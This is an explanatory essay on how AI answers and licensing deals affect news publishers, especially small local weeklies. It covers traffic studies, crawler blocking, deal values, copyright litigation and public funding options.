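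Suppose a weekly newspaper spends $60,000 on reporting and would earn $75,000 from visits. Without a licence fee, it can lose 20 percent of those visits and still cover its reporting costs. A fee of $15,000 raises that to 40 percent.

| Visits lost to AI answers | Income from visits | Balance without a fee | Balance with a $15,000 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $67,500 | +$7,500 | +$22,500 |
| 20% | $60,000 | 0 | +$15,000 |
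| 25% | $56,250 | −$3,750 | +$11,250 |
| 40% | $45,000 | −$15,000 | 0 |
| 50% | $37,500 | −$22,500 | −$7,500 |

The older causes reduce the same margin. If $10,000 of the weekly's costs is newsprint, an 18 percent price rise lifts F to $61,800. If advertisers also pay 5 percent less, r × N falls to $71,250. The weekly can now lose only 13 percent of its visits, even though no AI company has changed anything. Suppose it loses 15 percent and closes. It would have survived either the lost visits alone or the higher newsprint bill and weaker advertising alone, so the closure has no single cause.

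In the model, AI companies may also not pay for the reporting even though they need it. If one company pays the $15,000, the reporter keeps her job, and every other company's assistant can use her stories too, from the weekly's site or from a copy. Each company therefore does best if a competitor pays, which economists call the free-rider problem. Unless the stories are worth $15,000 to a single company, the weekly may close even though its stories are worth far more than that to all the companies together.

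### The same problem in economic theory

Joseph Stiglitz, an economist at Columbia University, sees AI as a new case of a paradox he described with Sanford Grossman in 1980. As Fortune (2026) summarises it, if market prices already reflect everything anyone knows, nobody has a reason to pay to find anything out, and the information that made the prices accurate disappears.

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, apply this to news. Their producers earn money from advertising when readers visit, and AI and online platforms take a share λ of the time that readers would have spent with them. In the simplest case, where nobody publishes falsehoods, the amount of new information is

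I = [(1 − λ) × V / c]^(1 / (ε − σ))

V is the value that readers place on new information, averaged over those who can tell truth from falsehood and those who can't. The cost of producing information depends on c and on ε, which is greater than 1 because each extra story costs more than the last. The term σ is between 0 and 1 because readers' attention grows more slowly than the supply of news.

If, for illustration, ε is 2 and σ is 0.5, a λ of 0.2 cuts new information by 14 percent and a λ of 0.4 cuts it by 29 percent. No paper suddenly closes in the model, because it has a continuum of tiny producers who each report a little less. The weekly has one reporter and can't cut back so smoothly. But thousands of weeklies with different margins would close at different values of s, and their total output would fall along a curve much like the model's.

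AI can also help newsrooms by making information more useful to readers (a higher V) or cheaper to produce (a lower c). The ratio V / c would have to rise by 25 percent to offset a λ of 0.2. If software cut the weekly's reporting costs by a fifth, the weekly could tolerate losing 36 percent of its visits instead of 20 percent.

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet distinguish two ways producers lose readers. In the competitive effect, readers spend their time elsewhere, whether or not anyone has used the producer's work. In the "theft effect", a platform attracts readers with information it took from the producer. Paying the weekly for the use of its stories would compensate it for the second loss but not necessarily for the first.

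The model assumes that each producer's information is unique. This assumption fits the unclaimed clinic grant well but not a presidential speech. The model also leaves out subscriptions, which Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet say have well-known limits as a way to fund news.

In *Discussion of "The impact of AI and digital platforms"*, a published comment on the paper, the economist Wei Li (2025) finds the framework useful but points out that, without calibration, readers can't tell how large the effects might be. Li also asks for a clearer separation between the readers a publisher loses to AI and the new readers AI brings. If ChatGPT's link leads someone to the weekly for the first time, s gets smaller. Li adds that hallucinations currently limit how far people can replace news sources with AI. More accurate assistants could therefore cost publishers more.

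### How far traffic has fallen

In its 2026 report, Medill found a 50 percent drop in traffic to local papers' websites. The drop took place over four years, according to a Japanese summary, *米国のニュース砂漠、1年で26郡増加で238郡に 新聞170紙が閉鎖・統合* (久遠, 2026). Google introduced AI Overviews to all US users in May 2024, so about half of that period came before them.

The year before, Medill had reported a fall of more than 45 percent in four years at the 100 largest papers (Kennedy, 2025, *Digital startups are a bright spot*). Fortune (2025) noted that the comparison started from a pandemic peak in news reading.

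National sites have lost readers as well. *Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third* (Tobitt, 2026), published by Press Gazette, reports that monthly visits to the 50 largest US news websites fell 37 percent between July 2024 and July 2026, and that combined visits to the ten largest fell by almost a third. But July 2024 was an exceptional month for news, in which a gunman shot at Donald Trump and Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race, so visits would probably have fallen somewhat whatever Google did. Tobitt also names causes other than AI.

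If AI answers are reducing traffic to news sites, the loss should be clearest in visits from search engines. The Reuters Institute reports that search traffic to news sites fell by a third in one year, according to the Irish Examiner's *Publishers fear chatbots and AI search summaries mean another drop in traffic*. Media companies expect it to fall sharply over the next three years.

The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that people are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in Google's results. Padilla and colleagues found that people who take up language models search less and then visit fewer small websites. *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) cites both studies as reasons to expect harm to publishers. Neither study gives a value for s that the weekly could use. AI summaries may appear most often on questions with a short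 answer, where fewer people would have clicked anyway, so comparing searches with and without them can overstate how much the summaries reduce clicks.

### Thirty large news sites

Zhao, of Rutgers Business School, and Berman, of the Wharton School, tried to directly measure what happened to publishers. They combined the analytics company SimilarWeb's estimates of daily visits from October 2022 to July 2025 with Comscore's records of desktop browsing by a large panel of US households from 2022 to 2024. The household data matter because total visits can include bots. Zhao and Berman also used archived copies of each site's robots.txt and page code, and job advertisements matched to employers.

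The main sample is 30 sites. It includes CNN, *The New York Times* and Reuters, as well as ESPN, BuzzFeed and TMZ, but no county newspapers.

#### Visits and the August 2024 fall

In the December 2025 version of their paper, Zhao and Berman looked for dates when traffic shifted to a new level. They found no collapse right after the release of ChatGPT or of AI Overviews. The clearest drop came in August 2024. They compared the news sites with the 100 most visited retail sites over the six months before and after, weighting the retailers to match the news sites' earlier traffic. News visits fell 13.2 percent relative to retail, with a plausible range of 8 to 18 percent. A simpler comparison without the weighting showed a drop of 8 percent.

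Retail sites are a debatable baseline because the six months after August include Christmas shopping, which makes the news sites look worse by comparison. Those months also include a presidential election, which probably helped the news sites until November.

An analysis of where the visits came from found that search visits stayed roughly level around August 2024 and that most of the loss was in direct visits, where a reader types the address or uses a bookmark. This made AI summaries look less likely as the cause, because AI Overviews should reduce search visits first. However, the April 2026 version reports that search visits also fell after May 2024, when AI Overviews reached all US users. The timing now fits better, but other things changed that summer, including the news itself.

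#### What blocking did to traffic

About 80 percent of the sites blocked an OpenAI crawler, on different dates, and Zhao and Berman used those dates to estimate the effect of blocking. If one site blocked in August 2023 and another in November, the second site's traffic until November indicates what would probably have happened to the first without the block. Averaging many such comparisons gives the effect of blocking, provided that traffic to the sites being compared would otherwise have moved in parallel, as it did before the blocks.

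The estimated loss has shrunk with each analysis:

| Analysis | Total visits after blocking | Household panel |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025, monthly visits | −23.1% | −13.9%, statistically significant |
| A revised analysis, weekly visits | about −10% | about −9%, not significant |
| April 2026, weekly visits | about −7% | Similar pattern |

The 7 percent loss appears within six weeks of blocking, and after about 20 weeks it is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Zhao and Berman have replaced their earlier estimate of 23 percent and retitled the paper *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*.

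It is unclear why blocking AI crawlers would make publishers lose readers. Zhao and Berman suggest that AI assistants link less often to publishers that block them, or that people forget a brand that chatbots no longer mention. But many of the blocks date from 2023, and Zhao and Berman write that visits through language models began to emerge only in late 2025, so losing those visits is unlikely to explain a 23 percent drop. The smaller estimate is more plausible, though something else could have changed at the same time, such as a paywall.

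The researchers tested several other explanations for the fall. A recent drop in traffic did not predict which sites would block. The sites' other changes to robots.txt that month did not affect search engines' crawlers. The researchers also ran three tests that each assigned blocking dates at random 50 times. In two of these tests, no random assignment produced a fall as large as the real one.

To cover smaller publishers, the analysis was extended to the 500 news sites with the most visits in the household panel. The revised estimates of the effects of blocking were statistically indistinguishable from zero for sites of every size. The April version finds no negative effect for sites ranked 101 to 500. A county weekly would probably rank below all of these sites, and the panel records so few visits to small sites that it could easily miss a real change. Still, this evidence does not suggest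 that the weekly would lose readers by blocking.

Publishers that block AI crawlers to gain leverage in licensing talks may accept a short-term loss of traffic, as Zhao and Berman note. A site that earns $75,000 a year from visits would lose $5,250 if its traffic fell 7 percent for a full year, so blocking would pay if it raised the licence fee by more than that.

#### Jobs and pages

Falling traffic has not yet led publishers to advertise fewer newsroom jobs relative to other jobs. Publishers' total job advertisements declined after the pandemic, but those for writers and editors fell more slowly, so their share rose. Zhao and Berman conclude that AI had not replaced core newsroom work during the period they studied. However, job advertisements do not measure layoffs. Medill reports that McClatchy, Lee Enterprises and USA Today Co. made severe cuts at their papers in late summer 2026, a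 year after the study's data end.

Publishers also did not produce more text. Compared with retail sites, interactive elements such as buttons and forms grew by 68 percent on news pages after November 2022, and advertising and tracking components grew by 50 percent. Article elements fell by 31 percent, though this result is only weakly significant after correction for the number of tests. The extra advertising is an attempt to raise revenue per visit as visits fall. Revenue per visit has to rise by 15 percent to make up for a 13 percent loss of visits, but too many advertisements may drive more readers away.

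Across the 30 sites, traffic held up slightly better where publishers had added more images that adapt to the reader's screen (correlation r = 0.37). This is weak evidence for the advice to invest in richer formats, because the sample is small and there is no way to tell whether the added images or the better traffic came first.

### The Manchester Evening News and Google

Sarah Lester, editor of the *Manchester Evening News*, objects to Google's AI summaries as well as its search rankings. In a speech at a Parliamentary reception in November 2026, she described stories that Google had summarized with AI. A link to the original might still appear, but readers could get the information without following it. She also argued that licensing agreements don't necessarily compensate publishers for these wider changes in how people search. Her argument is close to Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's distinction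 between losing readers and losing the use of one's work.

Google ranked international outlets that had only agency copy above the paper's coverage of the synagogue attack, even though more than 10,000 websites had linked to the paper's reporting. Lester's complaint about this has little to do with AI, because a publisher loses readers to a poor ranking whether or not an AI summary appears at the top of the page.

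Google apologised for the ranking, according to Lester, but a similar problem came up this year after police stopped another alleged attack. The apology was not about AI summaries. Platforms say that naming their sources sends readers to publishers. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet say there is little evidence for this, and think AI will send even fewer readers because an answer that blends several sources gives people less reason to open any one of them.

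Lester's speech gives no figure for visits lost to AI summaries. Its numbers concern the BBC's expansion of local news, which Ofcom estimated would have an impact of 1 to 2 percent on local publishers. Another estimate in the speech puts the cost to the industry at about £12 million a year, but it is unclear whose estimate this is. These details come from an account that an AI writer drafted from an abridged version of the speech published in Press Gazette, and that Abu-Fadel edited.

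The *Manchester Evening News* reaches about 7 million visitors a month and sells subscriptions, but its breaking news and public-interest reporting remain free. Those are probably the easiest stories for an AI summary to replace.

### Do small outlets depend less on search?

A county weekly may lose less income to AI answers than these examples suggest. Its readers already know its name, many of them buy it on paper, and few other people search for its stories. If so, AI answers would mainly hurt national sites.

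Search traffic to small publishers fell by 60 percent in two years, according to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat reported in the trade newsletter Local News Industry Pulse. Axios reports in *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) that larger publishers are offsetting more of the loss with visits from other channels, such as email and apps. But Chartbeat's small clients may be specialist magazines or city websites, and are probably not weeklies that depend on print.

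A 60 percent fall in search visits also means a smaller fall in total visits. If search supplies a fifth of a paper's visits, the total falls by 12 percent, and the weekly in the example survives. If search supplies half, the total falls by 30 percent and the weekly closes. It closes if search supplies more than a third of its visits. An editor can find this share in the paper's own analytics, and it would be a better measure of the paper's exposure to AI answers than any national average.

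Total traffic to local media companies has fallen by 25 to 50 percent, according to Fran Wills, head of the Local Media Consortium, a cooperative of hundreds of local publishers. AdExchanger's *Local Publishers Hit By AI Traffic Drops Collaborate For Revenue Relief*, which reports Wills's estimate, says the losses directly reduce advertising revenue and opportunities to sell subscriptions. With a 25 percent drop, the weekly would be $3,750 short without a licence fee.

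The damage looks milder in the Local Media Consortium's own survey. *Local Media Industry Looks to Optimize Cross-Platform Ad Growth in 2026* (2026) reports that 72 percent of publishers said their digital revenue was flat or up in 2025. Publishers could lose visits and still keep their revenue if they earn more from each visit or from products that don't depend on visits. The National Newspaper Association's *Digital Gold Rush* reports that 92 percent of those surveyed had digital income from advertising, but 69 percent also used newsletters and 65 percent used branded content, which a sponsor pays for. The consortium's survey could not include papers that had already closed, and flat revenue buys less each year as costs rise.

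Some local sites are gaining readers. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Local newspaper traffic keeps falling, but some outlets posted sharp gains* that PennLive, the website of the Harrisburg *Patriot-News*, had 78 percent more visits in August than in July. Several of the gains came from redesigns, contests and major stories. One month's increase is weak evidence of a trend, but it shows that traffic still depends partly on what a newsroom does.

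For a weekly that depends mostly on print, the formula must also account for print income. Suppose $60,000 of the $75,000 comes from the printed paper and $15,000 from the website. The paper could then lose every online visit to AI answers and still just cover its costs this year. But if print income falls by 5 percent a year and costs stay the same, the weekly closes in the sixth year if it keeps all its online visits, in the third if it loses half of them, and in the first if it loses them all. Falling print income would close this paper in every case, and AI answers would close it up to five years sooner.

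## What licensing deals pay for and whom they reach

Licensing deals are contracts under which an AI company pays a publisher to use its articles for training, for display in answers, or both. With a licence fee of $15,000 a year, the weekly in the clinic example could survive losing twice as many online visits to AI answers as it could without the fee. But most of the money reported so far has gone to large publishers, because the contracts tend to pay for a big archive or a popular name, which a county weekly lacks.

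### What the AI company buys

| Form of payment | What the AI company gets | What raises the publisher's income |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee for an archive | Past articles to train on | A lot of text, and the means to sue |
| Fee for display | Current articles, with permission to summarise and quote them | A well-known name |
| Payment per crawl | One visit to one page | Many visits by bots |
| Payment per use | Current articles that contribute to answers | Many questions about its subjects |
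| Collective licence | Articles from many publishers under one contract | Whatever rule the group uses to share the money |

Many contracts combine training and display rights. The *Financial Times* licensed both its archive and its current reporting to OpenAI, while *Le Monde*'s contract with Perplexity covers answers but excludes training. A model trained on the weekly's archive might give the date the clinic opened, but an assistant with a display licence could quote the story about the October vote the morning it came out.

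Under payment per crawl, a bot must pay a price set by the site to access a page. TollBit says more than 7,000 publisher sites have installed its system. Cloudflare offered a similar system in 2025 but switched to payment per use in July 2026, according to *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026).

The switch favours buyers. Research by the company AirOps on more than 548,000 pages found that only about 15 percent of what ChatGPT retrieves appears in its final answers, so a publisher that charges per use may earn nothing from the other 85 percent. Pachal objects that pages an assistant doesn't cite can still shape its answer. An assistant might open the weekly's story, use it to confirm the closing date, and cite only the county's minutes. The weekly would earn money from that visit if it charged per crawl, but not if it charged per citation.

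In November 2026 Yahoo became the first company to take out a collective licence modelled on how Spotify pays musicians. Payments depend on how much of a publisher's content an AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of "Spotify-like" collective AI content licensing model*). A publisher might earn less when a product uses its article only to check a fact.

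Google is testing a programme that pays publishers when their work "significantly" contributes to an answer in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode, and Google decides what counts as significant. Davies and Guaglione (2026) report in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that publishers see a monthly sum on Google's dashboard for website owners, but not how Google calculated it. A publisher who thinks the sum is too low can leave the programme but has no figures with which to dispute it.

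None of these payments depends on what the reporting cost. A reporter spent an evening and had a conversation in a corridor to get the remark about the unclaimed grant, but under a usage licence it would earn less than a recipe that many people ask about.

### The main news deals

The sums below come from press reports compiled in Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026) and Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026). Everything-PR belongs to a public relations business and relies on other outlets' reporting, but it updated its list on November 26. Only about one in five of the deals it lists has a dollar figure.

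| Publisher | AI company | Date | Reported sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Springer | OpenAI | December 2023 | About $13 million a year for three years | Politico, Business Insider, *Bild* and others |
| *Financial Times* | OpenAI | April 2024 | $5–10 million a year | Archive and current reporting |
| News Corp | OpenAI | May 2024 | More than $250 million over five years | *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Times* and others |
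| *The New York Times* | Amazon | May 2025 | $20–25 million a year | Training, and summaries in products such as Alexa |
| People Inc. | Microsoft | November 2025 | Undisclosed, paid per use | Answers in Copilot |
| CNN, Fox News, USA Today Co. and others | Meta | December 2025 | Undisclosed | Current news for Meta's assistant |
| News Corp | Meta | March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years | Archive and new articles |
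| Publisher of *The Times of India* | OpenAI | September 2026 | About $5 million a year, unconfirmed | Not stated |
| Indian Express Group | OpenAI | September 2026 | About $3 million a year, unconfirmed | Not stated |
| More than 400 publications | Google | October 2026 | Undisclosed | Extra rights for Gemini and Google News |
| Associated Press | Anthropic | November 2026 | Undisclosed | Live election results in Claude |

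The deal in the last row is the least certain. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) treats it as done, but Everything-PR traces the news to two unnamed people who spoke to Adweek, and neither company has confirmed it.

The large sums are a poor guide to what an ordinary publisher gets. Future, the British owner of Tom's Guide, told investors that its contract with OpenAI was "not financially material". In 2024 OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year.

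### Have the large deals slowed?

Pachal, who advises media companies on their visibility in AI answers, argued in late October 2026 that big licensing deals were slowing and usage payments were replacing them. One publishing executive had told a London meeting that talks with AI companies had nearly stopped. Katya Gorchinskaya, a media consultant who keeps a database of AI projects in newsrooms, considers the market for deals with model developers effectively closed.

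Rob Kelly, who has tracked licensing since January 2023, disagreed in Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026). By June he had counted 91 public deals, 48 of them in news, and expected 36 new ones in 2026, up from 28 in 2024 and 12 in 2023. By late September his count was 99, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). That was eight more in roughly three months, slightly below the three a month he had projected. In November OpenAI signed two French groups, Figaro and the media division of the luxury company LVMH.

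The two views are easier to reconcile if the deals have become smaller. Of the deals that Everything-PR dates after News Corp's March contract with Meta, none has a reported value above $5 million a year, though most have no reported value.

The companies are also signing more deals for live access or attribution. Kelly counted 2 in 2023 and 18 in 2025. Training rights are becoming less common in the contracts, but Google was reportedly seeking broader permissions in June, including the right to train on publishers' work, according to MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026).

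### Local publishers with a deal

OpenAI appeared to be signing one publisher per country, usually the largest, one interviewee told the Reuters Institute. That pattern has since loosened, as the two Indian and two French deals show, but the newcomers are also big groups. The known deals that include local or non-profit newsrooms are these:

| Publisher | AI company | Date | What is known of the payment |
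|---|---|---|---|
| *Texas Tribune* (non-profit) | Perplexity | July 2024 | A share of advertising revenue |
| Hearst, including 40 newspapers | OpenAI | October 2024 | Undisclosed |
| Lee Enterprises | Perplexity | December 2024 | A share of advertising revenue |
| Axios | OpenAI | January 2025 | Funding to open four local newsrooms |
| Members of the News/Media Alliance | ProRata | March 2025 | Half the revenue from answers that use their work |
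| USA Today Co., including more than 200 local titles | Perplexity | July 2025 | A share of advertising revenue |
| USA Today Co. | Meta | December 2025 | Undisclosed |
| Reach (British national and regional papers) | Amazon | March 2026 | Depends on usage |
| Members of the News/Media Alliance | Bria | March 2026 | Half the revenue, by usage |
| USA Today Network and 16 other publishers | Snowflake | June 2026 | "Six-figure" deals |
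| Village Media (Canadian local news sites) | OpenAI | September 2026 | Funding, software credits and technical help |

The Snowflake deal is the only one in the table with even a rough sum. If the USA Today Network received just under $1 million and divided it equally among 200 local titles, each would get less than $5,000. Nobody outside the company knows how it divides the money, or whether any of it reaches a newsroom.

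The table lists no individual weekly paper. Small papers may still have unannounced contracts, since a former Meta dealmaker told Kelly there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one. Otherwise, they would most likely get a deal through a group. The News/Media Alliance, an American trade association, has about 2,200 members who can opt into its agreements with ProRata, an AI search company, and Bria, which supplies AI systems to businesses. Publishers in Bria's scheme get half of the revenue. To pay every member an average of $15,000 a year, Bria would have to earn $66 million a year from their articles.

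Publishers can also set standards as a group. Tobitt (2026) reports in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* that SPUR, a coalition that wants publishers to agree on common terms for AI licences, grew quickly in October 2026, when *The New York Times* was among those joining. Google's usage pilot has appealed more to small and mid-sized publishers than to large ones, though as far as Davies and Guaglione could establish, Google had approached only dozens of publishers.

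Some of the money for local journalism comes as grants. In 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft gave $10 million to a programme at the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, which first paid five newsrooms to each hire a fellow for two years. The fellows work on AI projects, mainly to improve the newsrooms' finances, rather than reporting local news. Two of the five newsrooms, *The Seattle Times* and *Newsday*, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in September 2026.

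### The weekly's share

Suppose an AI company paid the weekly newspaper one cent for each answer that cited it. To earn $15,000 a year, the paper would need 1.5 million citations, or 150 for each resident of a county of 10,000 people.

One cent is generous by the standards of at least one published price. Exa, a company that crawls the web and sells pages to AI developers, charges its customers $1 for every 1,000 pages of full text, a tenth of a cent per page. This is what a broker charges, and publishers might receive much less. Still, it gives an idea of what buyers currently pay for text:

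| Paid to the weekly per page | Pages needed for $15,000 | Per resident |
|---|---|---|
| One cent (assumed) | 1.5 million | 150 |
| A tenth of a cent (all of Exa's price) | 15 million | 1,500 |
| A twentieth of a cent (half of Exa's price) | 30 million | 3,000 |

More realistically, an assistant might answer one question a month per resident from the weekly, or 120,000 a year. The weekly would then earn $1,200 at one cent per answer and $120 at Exa's price. It would need 12.5 cents per answer to reach $15,000. Exa's price may be low partly because brokers often pay nothing for what they sell. "They do not create things, they resell things," Jonathan Roberts of People Inc. told Pachal. Prices would probably rise if the courts or better blocking forced brokers to pay for pages, but it would take more than a hundredfold increase to save this weekly.

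Flat fees would be affordable by comparison. Paying $15,000 a year to each of the roughly 5,400 newspapers in the United States would cost $81 million a year, while News Corp alone could reportedly receive up to $100 million a year from OpenAI and Meta together. But the free-rider problem gives each AI company little reason to negotiate 5,400 contracts.

### Whether a licence makes answers better

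A licence can improve an assistant's answer if it provides the full text of the original report instead of a copy or a search extract. It can also change which sources the assistant uses. For example, ChatGPT cites Associated Press stories that OpenAI receives directly.

However, a contract does not guarantee that an assistant will cite the original page. Perplexity sometimes cited republished copies of articles by its partner, the *Texas Tribune*. Chatbots also don't always need a contract to answer questions about a publisher's stories. Some answered most questions about BBC stories by using other outlets' coverage.

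So licences probably do least for accuracy on national news, where most of the money goes. But for the clinic, a licence with the weekly could determine whether the grant appears in the answer at all. Even then, it would help only the users of the company that signed it, just as Amazon's contract with *The New York Times* does not put the paper's reporting into ChatGPT or Claude.

Researchers could use OpenAI's agreement with Village Media to test whether licensing improves a chatbot's answers about local news. They could write questions from stories that only one outlet covered, in Canadian towns where Village Media publishes and in similar towns with another local paper, then ask both ChatGPT and an assistant without the licence. If ChatGPT did better than the other assistant only on questions from the Village Media towns, the licence would be the likely reason. Simply comparing licensed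 publishers with unlicensed ones would mislead, because the licensed ones are mostly large and other sites repeat their stories.

### How copyright law affects the price

An AI company that can lawfully use an article for free will pay only for what it cannot get otherwise, such as a fast feed, paywalled text or a publisher's agreement not to sue. The price of a license therefore depends on fair use, a doctrine in American copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh, among other things, whether the copying is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose, and whether it harms the market for the original.

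*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and its case is now before Judge Sidney Stein in New York, along with about a dozen others. On September 4, 2026, both sides asked him to decide the main questions without a trial. OpenAI counted 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million chat logs, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026). Both counts can be right because the first covers ChatGPT's output and the second covers what OpenAI copied.

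OpenAI relies on two rulings from California, *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which held that training on copyrighted works was fair use in those cases. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), the *Times* replies that the plaintiffs in those cases had not shown that AI products competed with their own. The US government has sided with OpenAI and urges courts to judge training separately from outputs.

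Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, takes a position between the two sides. It considers training the models behind ChatGPT probably fair, but not ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers. If Stein agreed, archives would lose most of their value as training text, and publishers would have more to sell when an assistant fetches a new story. That would suit a weekly better than a ruling on archives, since its archive is small and its new stories are often the only account of an event.

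Existing licences are evidence in the dispute, because a court is more likely to find harm if AI companies have used without payment what others buy. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, says there are robust markets for AI training licences. The law professor Matthew Sag replies that deals which grant access or avoid a lawsuit do not prove a wider market, and that licensing content at the scale of the internet is impossible (Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*). Collective licences weaken his argument about scale, because one contract can cover thousands of publishers.

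In June 2026, 35 publishers of about 400 community papers also sued OpenAI and Microsoft. On October 30, Rebuild Local News, the Institute for Rural Journalism, several associations of small publishers and a union filed a brief supporting the news publishers. They argue that unpaid use of news threatens community journalism (Rebuild Local News, *Local News Publishers, Unions and Advocacy Groups File Amicus Brief*, 2026). America's Newspapers, a trade association, filed its own brief the same day.

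Few weeklies could afford an AI lawsuit alone. *The New York Times* has spent more than $28 million on its lawsuit, according to the Bothell Reporter's opinion article *Local newspapers' AI lawsuit is a righteous battle* (2026). That amount would pay for the weekly's reporting for more than 460 years.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that small papers would gain if the publishers won. Its *Local News Could Lose in The New York Times vs. OpenAI Case* (2026) quotes the government's warning that licence fees would "disproportionately benefit legacy media outlets" because they have published so much. It adds that AI tools lower the cost of covering a school board and that a licensing requirement would make those tools more expensive. The sums reported so far support the government's warning. But who benefits depends on how the money is shared, and a licence that paid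 outlets by number of reporters would favour small papers much more than one that paid by the article.

A victory would also leave the most valuable part of local reporting unprotected, because copyright covers a story's wording but not its facts. "You can't copyright facts," a Perplexity spokesperson said when CNN sued the company. If an assistant reports the unclaimed grant in its own words, its developer might owe the weekly nothing, whichever side wins in New York.

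Stein admitted 56 outside briefs on November 6 and had not ruled by mid-November, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). A decision could come within months, and a trial could follow in 2027. Appeals are likely, so a weekly that is short of money this year cannot count on the outcome.

### Public money and levies

Payments based on usage will always be small for a story that few people ask about. Taxpayers fund libraries and courts without asking each user to cover the cost, and some governments support reporting in similar ways. Rebuild Local News promotes a tax credit for employing local journalists, publicly funded fellowships and more government advertising in local papers. According to its site, Maryland's governor has told state agencies to favour local news when they buy advertisements.

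An employment credit comes closest to paying for original reporting, because a paper must employ a reporter to receive it. A credit worth a quarter of the weekly's $60,000 reporting costs would bring in the same $15,000 as the licence, however often an assistant cited its stories. One objection is that much of the money would go to papers that would have kept their reporters anyway. Another is that a chain could claim the credit for staff who rewrite press releases. Officials would also have to decide who counts as a journalist, and the operator of the partisan *Kalamazoo Beacon* might apply.

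Government advertising needs no new tax, but it gives officials a way to punish a newspaper. If the county board provided a tenth of the weekly's income, the editor would have a reason to leave out the grant. A fixed formula reduces this risk, and a state agency that pays is at least one step removed from the county board.

In Britain, the BBC uses the television licence fee to pay for about 165 reporters at other news organisations to cover councils and similar bodies. The scheme pays them to attend meetings even when few people would click on the story, which no AI licensing deal does. Critics object that the BBC competes with the local papers it helps to fund. Any cut to the licence fee also puts the posts at risk.

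A levy on AI companies' revenue could raise the money, and an independent body could distribute it. Every company would have to pay, so none could leave the cost to a competitor. Many European countries already have a similar system for music, adding a charge to the price of devices that can store copies and sharing the proceeds among rights holders.

There are serious objections to a levy. Companies that make little use of news would also pay, and some might pass the cost on to customers. A levy usually comes with permission to copy, so publishers would probably lose the right to refuse. Companies can also stop carrying news. When Canada passed a law in 2023 to make large platforms pay publishers, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, divided among outlets according to how many journalists each employs. If an AI company dropped news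 as Meta did, its assistant would have to answer from official pages and imitation news sites.

Licences and levies that pay existing publishers also do nothing for a county without a publisher. Hiring one reporter for each of the 238 American news deserts, at the weekly's $60,000, would cost about $14.3 million a year, less than Amazon reportedly pays *The New York Times*. One person could not cover a whole county, and an organisation would still have to employ the reporter and edit and publish their work. In Saline County, Illinois, the nearest organisations able to do that might be a public radio station or the new student-staffed Southern Illinois Source.
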